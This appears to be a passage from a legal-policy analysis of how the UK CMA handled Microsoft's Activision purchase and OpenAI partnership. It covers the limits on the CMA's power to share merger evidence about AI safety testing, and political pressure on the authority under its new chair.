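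Microsoft had offered to license the games to rivals for ten years, but the CMA thought this would not protect competition. The European Commission accepted similar promises in May, and an American judge refused to halt the deal in July, which left the UK as the last major obstacle. In August Microsoft proposed a different deal, in which the publisher Ubisoft would buy the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area, including any new games from the next fifteen years. The CMA cleared this version on 13 October, and Microsoft completed the purchase the same day.

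The CMA, a single national authority, had changed who would hold streaming rights across most of the world. It could do so because Microsoft could not lawfully complete the purchase while its block stood, and because waiting was expensive. When the companies extended their deadline to October, Microsoft agreed to pay Activision up to $4.5 billion if the deal failed.

| | Activision | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
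| What Microsoft wanted | To buy a whole company | To keep a partnership that had run since 2019 |
| CMA's power to review the deal | Activision's UK turnover was high enough | The CMA found no new level of control |
| Finding on competition | A substantial lessening in cloud gaming | None |
| What the CMA could do | Block the purchase | Demand information and publish a decision |
| Effect of delay on Microsoft | It could not complete the purchase | The partnership carried on |

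The CMA has the most leverage before a deal is completed, but it has also acted afterwards. It made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images, after Meta had bought it. The more basic problem in the OpenAI case was that the CMA had no merger it could still review.

The Activision case also shows that the results can be narrow even when the CMA is in a strong position. California had sued Activision in 2021 over alleged harassment and discrimination at work, and the allegations were well known when the CMA examined the takeover. Microsoft's new deal covered streaming rights, because the CMA had found a problem in cloud gaming, but included nothing about the treatment of Activision's staff. Similarly, a deal involving an AI developer would not have covered its safety testing unless the CMA had linked that testing to a loss of competition.

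### What the CMA can demand to see

The CMA can demand a lot of information about a deal before establishing that it has the power to review it. Section 109 of the Enterprise Act lets it require companies to hand over documents and answer questions. OpenAI answered its first formal notice on 20 December 2023, more than fourteen months before the CMA launched a formal merger inquiry. A company that ignores such a notice without a reasonable excuse now risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Until January 2025 the largest fixed penalty was £30,000, a negligible sum for Microsoft.

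The CMA obtained internal papers on Altman's dismissal, on the negotiations before the 2023 agreements and on how the partnership worked afterwards. It cites one Microsoft document with a reference number above 606,000, which gives some idea of the volume. The papers also let the CMA check what the companies had told it. Microsoft and OpenAI had both given an early account of certain consent rights in their contracts, which the CMA contrasted with "numerous instances" from their own files. The published decision omits the details of those instances.

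Few outsiders have seen as much of how a frontier developer makes decisions as the CMA has. A safety evaluator would value the same access, at least to papers about testing and release dates. But the CMA can ask for documents only for a purpose connected with its own functions, and Part 9 of the Enterprise Act limits what it can do with them.

Under Part 9, information about a business that the CMA obtains through its merger work stays confidential for as long as the business exists, unless the Act provides an exception. Anyone who discloses it unlawfully can go to prison for up to two years.

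Suppose the CMA is reviewing an investment in Alder and finds an email in which managers cancel the pathogen tests to meet a launch date. An official wants to send the email to the government's AI Security Institute. Alder could consent, but it would have little reason to. If the email came from the investor's files, the CMA would normally need the investor's consent as well.

The CMA may also disclose information to help with its own work. It could show the institute's experts a technical document if it needed their help to understand how far Alder depended on the investor, but the experts could not pass the document on for another purpose. This exception would be difficult to use for an email about cancelled pathogen tests, which would probably not help the CMA with any question about control or competition.

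Another exception lets the CMA disclose information to help other bodies carry out functions under the Enterprise Act or under laws listed in one of its schedules, mostly laws on consumer protection, competition and regulated industries. The institute has no statutory functions, so this exception does not cover its evaluations. Ministers can add laws to the schedule, but Parliament would first have to pass a law giving the institute a function. The CMA can also disclose information for a criminal investigation, but cancelling a voluntary test is not a crime.

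Even when an exception applies, the CMA must consider whether disclosure would significantly harm the company's legitimate business interests, and whether it is necessary.

Two other routes look more promising. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers require the CMA to share information they reasonably need for their work under the Act. If the investment in Alder fell under the Act, a minister could obtain the email, seek technical advice and decide whether to impose conditions. The CMA could also use the email in a consumer case if Alder had advertised that it ran the tests.

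These rules leave little room for bargaining. An official who threatened to send the email to the institute unless Alder restored its tests would usually be threatening to break the law. Even if an exception allowed the disclosure, Alder could raise the objection that succeeded in *Congreve* if the official threatened disclosure to obtain an unrelated promise. The institute can ask Alder for the email directly, but Alder can refuse.

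### A chair removed and a steer towards growth

Companies will make concessions to an authority only if they believe it might otherwise intervene. The CMA's Activision decision in 2023 showed that it was willing to intervene despite some political backlash. Yan (2026), in *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy*, recalls that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded by calling the UK "bad for business". Macfarlanes suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a similar dispute over OpenAI.

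By then ministers were pressing the CMA to intervene less. In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, suggested in a speech to investors that the CMA was not taking economic growth seriously enough. In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his proposals for supporting growth. It made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair.

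The government then issued a new "strategic steer", a statement of what ministers want from the CMA. In it, ministers asked the CMA to support economic growth as the government's "overriding national priority". A steer does not bind the CMA in individual cases and cannot change its legal powers. But officials can respond to it in many lawful ways, such as by opening fewer cases or accepting remedies they might once have refused.

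The CMA's record has since become more lenient. City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* reported that the CMA cleared 36 mergers in 2025 and, for the first time since 2017, blocked none. One year is weak evidence, because the CMA blocks few mergers in any year and companies may have proposed safer deals, but a company deciding whether to make concessions will still notice the change.

The CMA also reviews deals faster now, which is good for business but reduces the pressure of delay. According to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), the average phase 1 review fell from 38 working days in 2023/24 to 29 more recently. Discussions before a formal review shortened from 71 working days to 57 in a year. Companies also sent the CMA 217 briefing papers in 2025/26, compared with 39 in 2017/18, hoping to show that their deals did not need a formal review.

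Gurr became permanent chair in February 2026 for a five-year term. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee approved him but questioned whether the CMA could act independently of government after his predecessor's abrupt departure, according to Mondaq's *Confirmation Of CMA Permanent Chair Highlights The Political Tightrope*. Gurr later agreed to stay out of any decision on whether to give Amazon strategic market status. Amber Darr, a competition law lecturer quoted by Yan, said his appointment called into question the CMA's credibility with large technology companies. She also saw him as a symbol of changes ministers had already made.

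### Two readings of the OpenAI decision

The CMA closed the OpenAI inquiry on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after Gurr, a former Amazon executive, became chair. Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, accused the government of having "defanged" the CMA. Foxglove's co-executive director, Rosa Curling, said in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* that the CMA had "sat on this decision for over a year". She thought it suspicious that the authority had found no problem within weeks of Gurr's appointment.

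Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, replied on LinkedIn that the inquiry had taken so long because the partnership kept changing. He said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health" on competition, but that the CMA had to stay within the remit Parliament had set.

Much of the evidence supports Bamford. The CMA had closed its Mistral and Anthropic inquiries on similar grounds while Bokkerink was still chair, and no chair could have reopened Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Microsoft reported the new computing terms before Bokkerink left. Bamford, who signed the decision, did not need Gurr's approval to apply the legal test.

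Foxglove's suspicion is still reasonable. At phase 1 the CMA needed only to believe that Microsoft might have gained de facto control. A bolder authority might have judged the case close enough to send to an independent group for a full investigation. Political pressure could have discouraged officials from sending it there, even if no one ordered them to close the case.

The delay may have mattered more than the new chair. The CMA judged the partnership "in its current form", so it took into account changes the companies had made during the investigation. In September 2024, Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and OpenAI had not yet closed its new funding round. If the CMA had decided then, it might have reached the same conclusion, but the decision would have been harder to defend.

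The law alone can therefore explain the result, though politics may have made the CMA less willing to test the law's limits. A safety commitment is no more likely under either explanation. Foxglove wanted the CMA to stop large technology companies from absorbing promising AI developers. An authority that fully shared that aim would still have asked for looser ties between Microsoft and OpenAI rather than a safety commitment.

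### Independent panels and the new prime minister

Starmer's government also planned to change who makes the final decisions in phase 2 cases. Members of an independent panel make them, rather than the staff who opened the investigation. The Competition Reform Bill would have given these decisions to sub-committees of the CMA's board. Critics quoted by Travers Smith said this would remove a "fresh pair of eyes" from the process.

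The effect on bargaining could have gone either way. Companies might have found it easier to negotiate with a board committee that worked closely with the CMA's staff, and the staff could have given firmer assurances about what the CMA would accept. But the board, whose chair had recently been removed by ministers, would also have been more exposed to political pressure. The competition test would have stayed the same.

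With the Bill apparently shelved, the panels remain for now. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has complained about the advantages large technology companies have over smaller British ones. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in July 2026 thought he might ask the CMA to use its digital markets powers more aggressively, which he could do quickly by issuing a new steer.

Mondaq reported in October that Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state for business, innovation, science and trade, had said there were no plans to change the steer that Starmer's government issued. Reynolds has also taken over decisions under the National Security and Investment Act, so the minister responsible for attracting investment can also attach security conditions to an investment in an AI developer.
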